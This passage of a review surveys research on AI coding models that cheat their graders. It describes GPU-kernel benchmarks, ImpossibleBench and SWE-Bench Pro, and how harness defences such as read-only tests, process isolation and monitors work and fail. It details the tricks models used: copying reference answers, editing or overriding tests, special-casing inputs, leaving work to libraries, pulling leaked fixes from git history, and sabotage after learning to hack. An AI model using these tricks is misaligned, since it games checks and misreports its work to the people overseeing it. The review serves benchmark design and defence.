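A submission that copies the PyTorch reference therefore gets a reward of about 1.3. In the simpler version of their training, the model wrote 16 answers to each task. The algorithm subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divided the difference by the group's standard deviation, and made answers with high results more likely. If 15 answers fail and get no reward while the sixteenth copies the reference, the copy's result is √15, or about 3.9. The result would be the same if the copy's reward were only 0.1, so a smaller reward for copying reinforces it just as strongly when every other answer gets nothing.

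This fits what Baronio and colleagues observed. A small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, rarely wrote a correct kernel and often copied the reference. Sometimes it wrapped a broken kernel in code that used PyTorch if anything went wrong. They switched to a stronger model, QwQ-32B, but it still left the computationally intensive operations in PyTorch and rewrote only the trivial ones.

They then gave zero reward to any submission whose text contained PyTorch's neural-network functions or the Python keywords used in these tricks. Such rules are crude, because harmless code can contain the same keywords and a model can reword its code to avoid them. With the rules in place, training raised the share of tasks solved from 56% to 82%, and the average speedup from 0.53 to 1.10. These figures are for the best of 16 attempts, with eight rounds of revision each, and do not show how much the rules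 contributed.

*DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, February 2026) compares training with and without a check that the submitted kernels run. The researchers trained a model based on Qwen3-8B to write kernels in Triton, a language that resembles Python. Their harness records which Triton kernels run and marks a submission wrong if none does. Without this check, the model stopped improving after about 50 training steps, but with it the model kept improving for much longer. In a model with 14 billion parameters, the check reduced hacking from about 20% of submissions to about 3% on tasks that combine several operations.

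A kernel may run but do almost none of the computation. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the model had written a kernel for a simple summation that took 0.014% of the GPU time and left everything else to PyTorch. They added a reward for the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels. A model could raise this share by making its kernels slow, but the bonus cannot exceed 1 and slow kernels reduce the speed term of the reward.

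Checks of this kind also change how good existing models look. Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TritonRL*, evaluated models with and without a test for shortcuts, which combines fixed rules with the judgement of another language model. They gave each model ten attempts per task and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded:

| Model | Single operations: outputs only | Single operations: with shortcut test | Combined operations: outputs only | Combined operations: with shortcut test |
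|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton (8B) | 87% | 57% | 94% | 1% |
| TritonRL (8B) | 81% | 78% | 77% | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, without kernel training | 25% | 23% | 56% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 | 73% | 63% | 65% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74% | 69% | 79% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 87% | 81% | 81% | 15% |

AutoTriton's developers trained it by reinforcement learning with a weaker rule, which required only that a Triton kernel appear in the code. It has the best or joint-best score in both columns without the shortcut test, and loses most when the test applies. Reinforcement learning on kernels can't fully explain this, because Qwen3-8B and the general-purpose models also lose most of their passes on the combined operations. Those models may have used PyTorch wherever it was convenient.

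The judging model could be wrong, and TritonRL had been trained against it. Woo and colleagues therefore repeated the single-operation evaluation with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, which was not used in training, and the scores changed by only one to three points. Their comparison with human judges covers only 22 kernels.

Liu and colleagues also tested AutoTriton on the combined operations and report that 30.6% of its kernels were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch. Woo and colleagues accept a solution for only 1% of the tasks. Most of this gap is probably because the two groups define a shortcut differently. Liu and colleagues require that some Triton kernel runs, while Woo and colleagues also reject submissions that leave the main operation to PyTorch.

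### Keeping the answer away from the kernel

Baronio and colleagues fixed the memory fault by running the submitted kernel before the reference, so no correct answer exists yet when the kernel runs. An empty kernel returns whatever was already in memory, and a search through the callers' variables finds no answer to copy.

In the new order, the submitted code runs before the reference and can affect it if both share a process. The submitted code could change y by overwriting the input arrays with zeros or replacing a PyTorch function that the reference uses. The prefix-sum submission altered PyTorch for the whole process when it disabled the waiting command. The tester should therefore keep a separate copy of the inputs and compute the reference in another process.

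*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each kernel inside a complete AI framework and measures time and accuracy in separate processes, so the kernel can no longer search the scorer's variables or replace its clock. Liu and colleagues start a fresh process for each evaluation, mainly to contain crashes, but this is not enough to prevent such tampering unless the reference also runs outside the kernel's process.

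The harness can also clear free GPU memory before the kernel runs, which takes little compute. It fills the memory with NaN ("not a number"), a value that matches nothing in an ordinary comparison, so any element the kernel fails to write causes a mismatch. This also catches kernels that leave out part of the output by mistake.

None of these measures stops a kernel from calling the library. For that, the harness has to record what ran on the GPU.

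### Wrong kernels that pass without cheating

Even a fully protected comparison accepts wrong kernels if the inputs are too uniform. When METR re-evaluated KernelBench in 2025, it removed 43 tasks. In some, the correct outputs were around 0.01 or smaller, so a kernel that returned only zeros could fall within the tolerance. Others had a constant answer. One averaged a softmax, which turns n numbers into n positive numbers that sum to 1. The average is always 1/n, so a program that ignores its input and returns 1/n is correct. The Stanford lab later repaired or replaced tasks of this kind.

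Testing only fixed input shapes can hide other errors. A softmax kernel typically processes a row in blocks whose length is a power of two. If the row is shorter than the block, the kernel has to fill the empty places with minus infinity, which adds nothing to the sum because e^−∞ = 0. If a programmer fills them with 0 instead, each empty place adds e^0 = 1. For the row [0, 0, 0] in a block of four, every output should be 1/3, but the faulty kernel gives 1/4. A row of 256 numbers in a block of 256 leaves no empty places, so the faulty kernel gives the correct output.

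This is one of the faults that Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted in nine kernels. All nine passed a check that used one fixed shape. Sarkar's alternative check varies the shapes, calculates the reference with 64-bit numbers and uses a separate tolerance for each operation. It rejected all nine and accepted 15 correct kernels. The faulty softmax kernel failed 13 of 30 random cases. It passed all ten cases with regular shapes but failed six of ten with shapes chosen to be awkward.

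Sarkar wrote the faults himself, modelled on errors that language models are known to make, so the result does not show how often real models make them. The result also does not fully carry over to KernelBench. One fault drops a factor of 0.5 from GELU, a common function in neural networks, which doubles every output. For an input of 1, the kernel would return 1.68 instead of 0.84. KernelBench allows a deviation of about 0.02 there and draws its inputs from a normal distribution, so it would reject this kernel at once. The softmax example is much better evidence against fixed shapes.

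Another of Sarkar's faults shows why the distribution of the inputs matters. The normalisation RMSNorm divides each number in a row by the square root of the average of the row's squares, and the faulty kernel leaves out the square root. In a long row of standard normal numbers, the average of the squares is very close to 1, and so is its square root, so the omission hardly changes the output. If every input is twice as large, the average is about 4, so the kernel divides by about 4 instead of 2 and its outputs are about half what they should be.

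KernelBench v0.1 lets testers draw inputs from distributions other than the default normal one, including some with more extreme values and some with only positive values. Li and colleagues compared outputs on 1,000 random inputs instead of five. A kernel that is wrong on 1% of inputs has a 95% chance of passing five tests and about a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000. But more inputs of the same shape would never expose the softmax fault.

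### Times that no GPU can reach

The Stanford lab also recommends comparing the measured time with the physical limits of the hardware. Its example is the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on Nvidia's H100:

1. The product takes about 2 × 4,096³ operations, or 137 billion (137 GFLOP).
2. The H100 performs at most about 990 trillion of these operations per second (990 TFLOP/s). The arithmetic therefore takes at least 0.138 milliseconds.
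3. The GPU has to read both matrices and write the result, about 100 million bytes in all. At 3.35 trillion bytes per second, this takes about 0.03 milliseconds.
4. The GPU can do both at once, so the longer time is the limit. If the harness reports less than 0.138 milliseconds, something is wrong.

This check works even if the trick is unknown. It catches the empty kernel, the copied answer and the hidden stream whenever the reported time is impossibly short. It misses a false time that is still possible, such as 0.25 milliseconds for a kernel that really needs 0.5.

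The tester also has to count the work that the task requires, which may be less than the reference does. If one of the two matrices is diagonal, a legitimate kernel only has to read the other one, scale its rows and write the result. That takes about 0.02 milliseconds, which would be flagged as impossible under a limit based on the full product. The limit also depends on the number format, because the H100 is much slower with 32-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. A kernel with an undisclosed switch from 32 to 16 bits could beat the 32-bit limit even when the timing is accurate.

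Very short tasks are hard to judge in any case. In the first version of KernelBench, dozens of tasks took only microseconds, and much of that was the fixed time needed to start a kernel. The lab enlarged them so that most take between 1 and 15 milliseconds on an H100. The time for one simple operation rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

### Checking a matrix product without a reference answer

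For matrix products, a tester can do without a reference answer. In the 1970s, the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a product that is much faster than calculating it. Suppose the kernel claims that C is the product of the n × n matrices A and B. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a vector r of n random zeros and ones, after the kernel has delivered C.
2. Multiply B by r, and then A by the result.
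3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two resulting vectors differ.

The vectors are equal if C is right and differ with a probability of at least one half if C is wrong. When C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. Element i of the vector Dr is d × r_j plus a sum that does not depend on r_j. Whatever that sum is, element i can be zero for at most one of the two equally likely values of r_j.

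The probability that a wrong matrix passes checks with k independent vectors is at most 1/2^k. For n = 4,096, each check takes about 6n² operations, or 0.1 GFLOP. Twenty checks take about 2 GFLOP, compared with 137 GFLOP for the full product, and a wrong matrix has a chance of less than one in a million of passing them all.

The tester's memory never contains the correct product, so the kernel cannot copy it or inherit it as a leftover result. The tester still has to protect A, B and the check itself, and must not reveal r in advance, because anyone who knows r can construct a wrong C that passes. A kernel that calls PyTorch's multiplication routine also passes, because its output is correct.

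The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but GPUs round their results. The two vectors therefore differ slightly even when the kernel is correct, so the tester needs a tolerance, and the check can miss small errors. Suppose the entries of A and B are standard normal numbers and the kernel stores C in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI. Typical entries of C are then around 64, with rounding errors of about 0.1 each. Multiplying by r sums about 2,000 entries per row, and their rounding errors add up to about 5. With 4,096 rows, some will deviate by nearly 20, so the tolerance has to be about that large. A single entry that is wrong by 10 would pass, although KernelBench's element-by-element comparison would catch it.

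If a kernel calculates and stores its results in 32-bit numbers, a tester can avoid rounding errors by filling A and B with small whole numbers. All the sums are then exact, so the check can require an exact match. But the check then covers only such inputs, and a kernel could detect them and treat them differently.

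## Experiments that vary what a coding model can edit and read

METR's kernel tasks showed that o3 would copy a reference answer or override an equality test when it could. METR did not run the same tasks with and without each protection, so its results do not show how much any one of them would have helped. Other researchers have kept the tasks fixed and changed what the model can edit or read. The most informative of these comparisons uses tasks that can be passed only by cheating.

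### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, took tasks from two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and altered the tests so that they contradicted the written description. LiveCodeBench contains programming-contest problems that need a single function. SWE-bench contains real issues from open-source Python projects, where a fix may involve several files. The researchers told each model to put the description first and not to modify the tests. A program that follows the description fails the altered tests, so a model can pass only by violating these instructions.

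One LiveCodeBench problem asks for a function that counts the whole numbers in a given range that are divisible by k and have as many even digits as odd ones. For the range 10 to 20 and k = 3, the multiples of 3 are 12, 15 and 18. Only 12 and 18 have one even digit and one odd digit, so the correct answer is 2.

The benchmark alters tests in two ways. The one-off version changes a single expected answer, here from 2 to 3. A model can pass by special-casing this input, so that its function returns 3 for it and counts correctly otherwise. A conflicting version would keep the test that expects 2 and add another that expects 3 for the same input. No function that returns a plain number determined by its input can pass both. To pass, a model has to change the tests, redefine equality, or return different values for the same input.

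Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For SWE-bench, the researchers checked that each altered test failed on both the gold patch and the unrepaired code, and discarded those that did not (8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones). This left 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks, each in both versions.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) object in *EVILGENIE* that many of the violations consist of repairing a faulty test, which would arguably be desirable if nobody had forbidden it. The rates therefore measure how often models break an explicit instruction in order to pass, and are weaker evidence of an intent to deceive.

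### How often models passed

In October 2025, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks and o3 passed 49%. GPT-5 passed only three of the 103 one-off LiveCodeBench tasks (2.9%).

These rates come from the strictest of several prompts, which told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time with looser prompts and 1% with the strictest. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. Wording mattered less on SWE-bench, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate on conflicting tasks from 54% to 66%.

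On SWE-bench, models cheated more often when the original task was easy, perhaps because cheating in a complicated project still requires some understanding of it.

### Editable, read-only and hidden tests

In the main experiment, models could read and edit the tests. Zhong and colleagues then repeated the SWE-bench tasks under two stricter conditions. In the read-only condition, the harness restored the original tests before scoring, so edits could not affect the result. In the hidden condition, models could not see the tests.

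Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped models from passing by editing the tests, but they could still special-case inputs or override equality comparisons. The table shows which of the four methods each condition still allows, judging by how the methods work.

| Method | Editable | Read-only | Hidden |
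|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the test | open | closed | closed |
| Return an object that equals anything | open | open | open |
| Count the calls and change the answer | open | open | only by guessing the tests |
| Special-case the tested input | open | open | only by guessing the tests |

The near-zero rate with hidden tests is partly due to the experiment's design. A model that cannot see the altered test does not know to answer 3 and has no reason to expect an honest solution to fail. According to Zhong and colleagues, most of the few passes seem to come from solutions general enough to handle unexpected tests. A model could also pass unseen tests with an object that equals anything, but models apparently had little reason to try this when they could not see a failing test. The result therefore does not show that hidden tests would stop a model determined to cheat.

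Models also lose useful information when they cannot see the tests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares showing and hiding the tests from earlier requests in a series of changes, and identifies two benefits of showing them. Visible tests show an agent when it has broken existing behaviour, and they reveal names, signatures and conventions that later work relies on. If a description does not name a new function, a model can write an otherwise correct program and still fail the tests because it guessed the wrong name.

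### Why read-only tests help some models more than others

Zhong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 sort the successful violations by method. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their violations, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time. On the one-off tasks, OpenAI's models mostly used special-casing, and the other models again mostly edited the tests.

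One altered test for Django, a web framework, required the same error code to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 wrapped the error code in an object that compared equal to any string. In another Django task, o3 wrote objects whose equality test gave a different result after an ordering comparison, which satisfied two contradictory assertions in turn. Restoring the test files would not have stopped either trick.

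The shares allow a rough estimate of what read-only tests would achieve if no model switched methods:

- Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting tasks, and at most 21% of those violations did not involve editing tests. Its rate would fall to about 10% or less (0.50 × 0.21).
- GPT-5 cheated on 54%, and used each of the three other methods in more than 14% of its violations, so together they account for more than 42%. Its rate would stay above about 22% (0.54 × 0.42).

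The real reduction may be smaller than estimated, because a model whose edit has failed can try something else in its next submission. The shares also combine runs with two sets of tools, while the rates come from only one set. Still, the estimate agrees with the observation that read-only tests were particularly effective for Opus 4.1. The same protection can remove most of one model's false passes but leave many of another's, so a tester can't assume that it will work equally well on both.

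### Feedback and the option to stop

Models could submit up to ten times and saw which tests had failed. Compared with a single submission, this raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the average cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. Feedback helps a model correct an honest mistake, but on an impossible task it only shows the model that its honest solution failed.

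The standard procedure also required models to keep working for a fixed number of turns. In another variant, a model could end the task by submitting a short phrase asking for human intervention. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a relatively small loss of performance on the original tasks. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

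For GPT-5, the option to stop probably did more than read-only tests could, although it blocked none of the routes in the table. It works only as long as the model prefers to stop. Reinforcement learning that gave no reward for stopping and full reward for a false pass could weaken that preference.

### Repetitions with 2026 models

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) ran newer Claude models on 348 of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 cheated in 28% to 30% of runs, and Fable 5 in 18%. About two thirds of the cheating runs edited the tests. Opus 4.1 had cheated in 50% of runs in 2025, but the earlier models had 50 turns per task and the newer ones could exchange up to 300 messages, so the difference doesn't reliably measure progress.

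The study mainly examined what models remember from earlier work. Each model first completed ten maintenance jobs in which it was right to edit a test, because the program was correct and the test was out of date. The model kept notes for later sessions. With these notes, Opus 4.8's cheating rate on the impossible tasks rose from 29% to 74%, while Fable 5's barely changed.

Across all five models, the share of runs in which the model edited tests doubled from 18% without notes to 36% with them. Edits made up 67% of the cheating without notes and 83% with them, so other methods accounted for about 9% of runs without notes and 7% with them. The whole increase in cheating therefore came from edits, which are the only cheating method that read-only tests block.

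Liang and colleagues also tested the models on 50 small programs with broken safeguards, where the existing test was correct and the model could not change the program. The right response was to leave the test failing and report the problem. In 3% of runs without notes and 82% of runs with them, Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer caught the fault. In one case, a permission check gave unknown users an administrator's rights, and most of the altered tests required the program to let those users delete. Across the five models, 79% of the altered tests kept the same input and replaced the expected answer with the faulty output. This is the simplest form of tampering in the fixed-set argument, setting y_i to P(x_i), and a write-protected test file would have prevented it.

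Read-only tests would have helped much less in the other repetition. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave the LiveCodeBench tasks to three Claude models that could edit the tests. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 one-off tasks (43%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90, and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60. No model passed a conflicting task. All the passes came from special-casing, and no model left a test edited at the end of a run, though in three runs Sonnet 5.5 disabled a failing assertion and then restored it.

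Ghosh counted 55 violations, including those in runs with a warning about monitoring. In 16 of them, the model wrote the special case before running any test. It did not need feedback from a test run because it had already seen the wrong answer in the test file.

Short additions to the prompt sharply reduced cheating here too. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 tasks without an addition, on 6 when the prompt ended with "This session is recorded", and on 1 when the prompt told it not to special-case tests. Its success on the unaltered tasks hardly changed. When asked, the models disclosed the special case in a final report for all 55 violations, but Sonnet 5.5 had never mentioned it while working.

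Neither study varied the models' access to the tests, so the benefit of read-only tests for these newer models is an inference from the methods the models chose. All of these cheating rates come from Claude models. *CheatBench* (September 2026), a broader benchmark covering mathematics, office work, coding and other fields, concludes that frontier models still have a high propensity to cheat. It warns that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities the benchmark's designers had planted. The same caution applies to impossible tests.

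### Locking the evaluator and the data separately

A coding model can cheat by editing a test or by reading its answers, and in ImpossibleBench both depend on the same files. Atinafu and Cohen separated the two in March 2026, using tasks in which an agent improves a machine-learning model. Against their scripted attacks, locking the evaluation code and locking the held-out data each blocked only one kind of cheating, so both were necessary.

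The lock on the evaluation code works like the read-only condition in ImpossibleBench. The agent can still edit the evaluation script in its workspace, but the harness computes the score with a clean copy stored elsewhere. When the data is locked, the training code gets an error if it tries to open a held-out file.

A scripted attack always tries both to tamper with the evaluation and to read the held-out data, so it shows what each lock can stop but not which lock is needed against a real agent. Atinafu and Cohen also ran agents with an ordinary request to improve the score. These agents tampered with the evaluation in half of the runs and never tried to read the held-out data. Locking the evaluation code alone therefore reduced successful cheating to zero, while locking only the data left it at 50%.

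That figure is weak evidence about other agents. The experiment used two small language models, TinyLlama and Qwen, each in two agent designs with equal numbers of runs. Both models had a rate of one half, which would result if one design always edited the evaluator and the other never did. The experiment also counted any edit to the main evaluation script, even a harmless one, as an attempt.

Locking the evaluation code made the median run 25% to 31% longer, partly because the agents' repeated edits triggered extra trusted evaluations. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, both locks together added about 2% to the run time. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) uses a similar setup for 38 research tasks. The agent can read one scorer and sometimes edit it, while a second scorer in an isolated container recomputes the result on data the agent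 cannot access.

### Held-out tests as detectors

Testers can also withhold only some of the tests. In November 2025, Gabor and colleagues did this with 154 difficult LiveCodeBench problems. They withheld 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, and put the rest in a folder that the agent could edit, along with a test script. The agents were Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

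Nearly all of these problems have an honest solution. On the 145 clear ones, the researchers found cheating in only five of 435 attempts, four with hard-coded answers and one with an edited test script. The other nine problems were ambiguous or had faulty tests. One of them asks for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but for the input 1 its test accepts only (20250126, 1). The agents hard-coded answers in 9 of 27 attempts on these nine problems. GPT-5 did so on four of the nine, although it hardly ever cheated on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more willing to hard-code an answer that is arbitrary but correct than one that is wrong.

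They then compared ways of detecting the cheating. An agent that passes the visible tests and fails a withheld one looks suspicious, and this happened 14 times:

| What the agent had done | Cases |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 7 |
| A shortcut that works for some inputs, such as always answering 0 for large ones | 3 |
| An honest but slow program | 3 |
| An honest program that missed an unusual input | 1 |

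The withheld tests also missed some cheating. On the ambiguous problems, three hard-coded programs passed every visible and withheld test, while other attempts at hard-coding failed the visible tests. GPT-5 did better as a judge of the submitted code. On the clear problems, it caught every known case of reward hacking and raised one false alarm. The researchers concluded that withheld tests added very little to such a judge, although their comparison included only 12 cases of reward hacking.

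This is consistent with the near-zero cheating rate for hidden tests in ImpossibleBench, because the two experiments used hidden tests for different purposes. Zhong and colleagues hid every test to see whether models would still obtain false passes. Gabor and colleagues left most tests visible and used the others afterwards to detect cheating. If a program written without cheating fails a withheld test, it is a false alarm for a detector, but a verifier is correct to reject it because it does not work.

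The withheld tests worked quite well as a barrier. On the clear problems, no hard-coded program passed them, and the submission with the edited test script passed because its solution was correct. The only wrong programs that passed were three of Claude Code's partial shortcuts, which matched the withheld cases because the test suite was weak. This is the coverage problem again, and keeping the tests secret does not solve it. Gabor and colleagues regard withheld tests as a decent filter against outright reward hacking.

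The judges' success also depends on the task. In ImpossibleBench, Claude judges caught 86% to 89% of the violations on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where changes are larger. Opus 4.1 once justified a violation as "backward compatibility", and the Claude Opus 4 judge accepted the explanation. On Ghosh's single-function tasks, a Sonnet 5.5 judge caught all 55 violations.

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested model judges on 517 artificial but realistic records of coding sessions, 249 of them harmless. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 63% when it could compare several sessions and 45% when it saw them one at a time. Both false alarms and misses lower the score, so it is not the share of hacks caught. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the records and was instructed to make the hacks subtle, which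 probably makes them harder to detect than most natural hacks. A judge that works well on contest problems may therefore be a poor substitute for protected tests in a large project.

### Training with a test function that the model can overwrite

The models in all of these experiments had already finished training. *Steering RL Training*, published in December 2025, instead examines what happens when a model learns in an environment with a writable verifier. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small model, on programming problems. The harness checked each solution by calling a function named run_tests, which contained the real tests. It was deliberately flawed so that if a submission defined its own run_tests, the harness would call that one instead.

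The prompt named the function but did not mention the flaw. It also included no wrong tests, because a model that faces a wrong test may be unsure which instruction to follow. Before training, the model tried to exploit the flaw in 0.09% of its answers. It discovered the flaw in every run, after 80 to 100 training steps. Some of its replacement functions did nothing, and others printed the test values without comparing them with anything.

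The researchers compared this with training in a protected environment, and with several monitors that watched for the hack. One of these was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. When a monitor flagged an answer, the training either subtracted a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution or dropped the answer altogether. The table gives the average over three runs per set-up, measured after training on problems where the flaw was present:

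| Test function during training | Monitor | Answers that exploited the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Can be overwritten | none | 79% |
| Protected | none | about 0% |
| Can be overwritten | perfect, with penalty | about 0% |
| Can be overwritten | perfect, flagged answers dropped | 0.9% |
| Can be overwritten | 90% accurate, with penalty | 15% |
| Can be overwritten | probe, with penalty | 0% |

Protection during training prevented false passes. The model trained in the protected environment also hardly ever used the flaw when it later had the chance, because training had never rewarded it for doing so.

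A perfect monitor worked about as well, but it requires the results of running each solution on the real tests. A tester with a protected copy of those tests could use it to grade solutions directly, without the monitor. Perfect monitors are therefore mainly useful as a benchmark for realistic ones, which work without those results.

A good monitor can fail because of how the rewards are set. A model earns 3 points for passing and 0.5 for code that runs, and loses 3 if flagged. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, a hack earns 0.5 points if caught and 3.5 if not, or 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability s earns 0.5 + 3s, minus 0.3 on average for false alarms, so hacking earns more on average whenever s is below 20%. In the protected environment, a fake test function earns at most the 0.5 points for code that runs, so hacking never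 earns more than an honest attempt.

The probe's success in 2025 does not seem to carry over to other probes. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) repeated the experiment with ten runs per set-up, and most runs still ended in reward hacking despite penalties from an ordinary probe or a language-model judge. The results need not conflict, because the ordinary probe was trained on other kinds of data, whereas the 2025 probe was trained on examples of this specific flaw. A developer who does not yet know about a flaw has no such examples. Wong and colleagues also found less hacking when the training included easier problems, as the calculation would suggest, because a higher s raises the expected reward for honest work.

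How readily a model finds a flaw also varies. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, a project with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, Qwen models were very slow to learn to hack unless prompted to look for exploits. The prompt in the overwritable-tests experiment included the name of the function to replace, which may be why the model found that flaw so quickly.

### What models do after learning to exploit tests

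A model that learns to cheat on its tests may also change in other ways. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about reward hacks, through artificial documents or its prompt, and then trained it in coding environments that had exploitable checks and that Anthropic had used for real models.

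The model learned the hacks, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and, when working as a coding agent, tried to sabotage code, including the code for the study itself. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

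If this result generalises, training with a writable verifier can damage the model as well as produce false passes, and filtering out the bad programs afterwards will not undo that damage. The researchers told the model about the hacks in advance, so the study does not show how often this would happen to a model that had to discover them itself.

Preventing the hacks also prevented the wider misbehaviour. So did inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents the hack as acceptable. The model still learned to exploit the tests but no longer generalised to sabotage and deception. *Steering RL Training* tested the same remedy for a different purpose, which was to stop the model from hacking once the permissive prompt was removed. It gave only modest protection, and the results varied widely between runs. Inoculation may therefore limit what a model learns from a flawed verifier,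 but the tester still has to repair the verifier to get reliable passes.

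## Bug fixes graded by hidden tests on public repositories

In ImpossibleBench, models could read and edit the SWE-bench tests. Normally, the harness withholds these tests from the model and adds them only for grading, so the model can't read or change them. But SWE-bench takes its bugs from public open-source projects, whose developers fixed them long ago and published the fixes. Those developers also wrote the tests to check their own fixes, not to grade other people's.

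### How SWE-bench grades a patch

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task pairs an issue, which is a bug report or feature request on the website GitHub, with the pull request that resolved it. A pull request is a proposed set of changes, and here it contains both the gold patch and new tests. Grading works as follows:

1. The harness restores the project to its state just before the fix, inside a container, an isolated environment with the right software installed.
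2. The model reads the issue and the old code, and edits the code.
3. The harness adds the tests from the pull request.
4. It runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the gold patch, so they show whether the model has broken something else.
5. The model's patch passes if every test in both groups passes.

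The reference therefore consists of the expected values written into the tests and the list of tests that should pass. Both come from one human fix.

According to *UTBoost* (2025), OpenAI had 93 professional developers check SWE-bench tasks to create SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that they considered sound. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced a harder successor that requires longer code changes, and Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 each solved 23% of its tasks. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript, each with written requirements. The paper called the benchmark "contamination-resistant", meaning that models should not already know the answers.

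### Fixes left in the repository's history

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, May 2026) describes a weekend of reinforcement learning at Poolside, a company that develops coding models. The SWE-Bench Pro score of its model Laguna M.1 unexpectedly jumped by 20%, to about 64%. That would have put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models, but its scores on other benchmarks had not changed.

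These projects record their changes in git, which stores every past version as a commit. Whoever built the containers had copied each project with its full history and then set the working files back to the commit before the fix, so the later commits were still in the copy. Laguna M.1 searched the history for a function named in its task, found the commit that fixed the bug and printed the changes.

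Poolside deleted the later commits. The agent then tried to copy the project from GitHub, where the fix was still public. Poolside blocked GitHub, although the software that set up the agent and graded its work also needed the site. After that, agents searched web archives, another code-hosting site and package registries, where any release published after the fix contains it.

Each of these measures removed one copy of the answer and left the others:

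| Where the fix survives | How an agent gets it | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Later commits in the container | Searches the project's record | Deleting those commits |
| GitHub | Copies the project or opens the pull request | Blocking the site |
| Archives, mirrors, package registries | Downloads a page or a later release | Blocking the whole network |
| The model's memory of its training data | Recalls it | Using tasks that are newer or private |

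Deleting the history can work well to stop models from finding answers there. *The Verification Horizon* reports that Qwen-Turbo still searched the history in 21% of attempts at the Qwen Team's cleaned training tasks. Those attempts passed slightly less often than average (57% against 60%), presumably because there was nothing left to find.

Even a careful deletion can miss a copy in the container. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, describe a SWE-Bench Pro task whose history they had sealed. When they replayed the command that had once revealed the fix, it no longer worked, but this showed only that they had blocked that exploit. They then let agents attempt the task afresh, and one of seven found a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere in the container.

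### How much the leaks raised scores

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain at Cursor, a coding tool company, measured how often Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieved existing fixes on SWE-Bench Pro. An AI model reviewed 731 attempts without knowing which had passed. In 57% of them, Opus found the accepted pull request or the corrected file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's history. Of the attempts that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix.

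Jain then reran the benchmark with the history removed and network access limited to package registries. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point.

Opus's score fell only 14 points when the routes were closed, much less than the amount of copying would lead one to expect. If 63% of its passes came from retrieval, those passes covered about 55% of all tasks (0.63 × 87.1), so the model apparently solved about three quarters of those tasks anyway. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for another frontier model, which had copied fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of the 351, or about two thirds.

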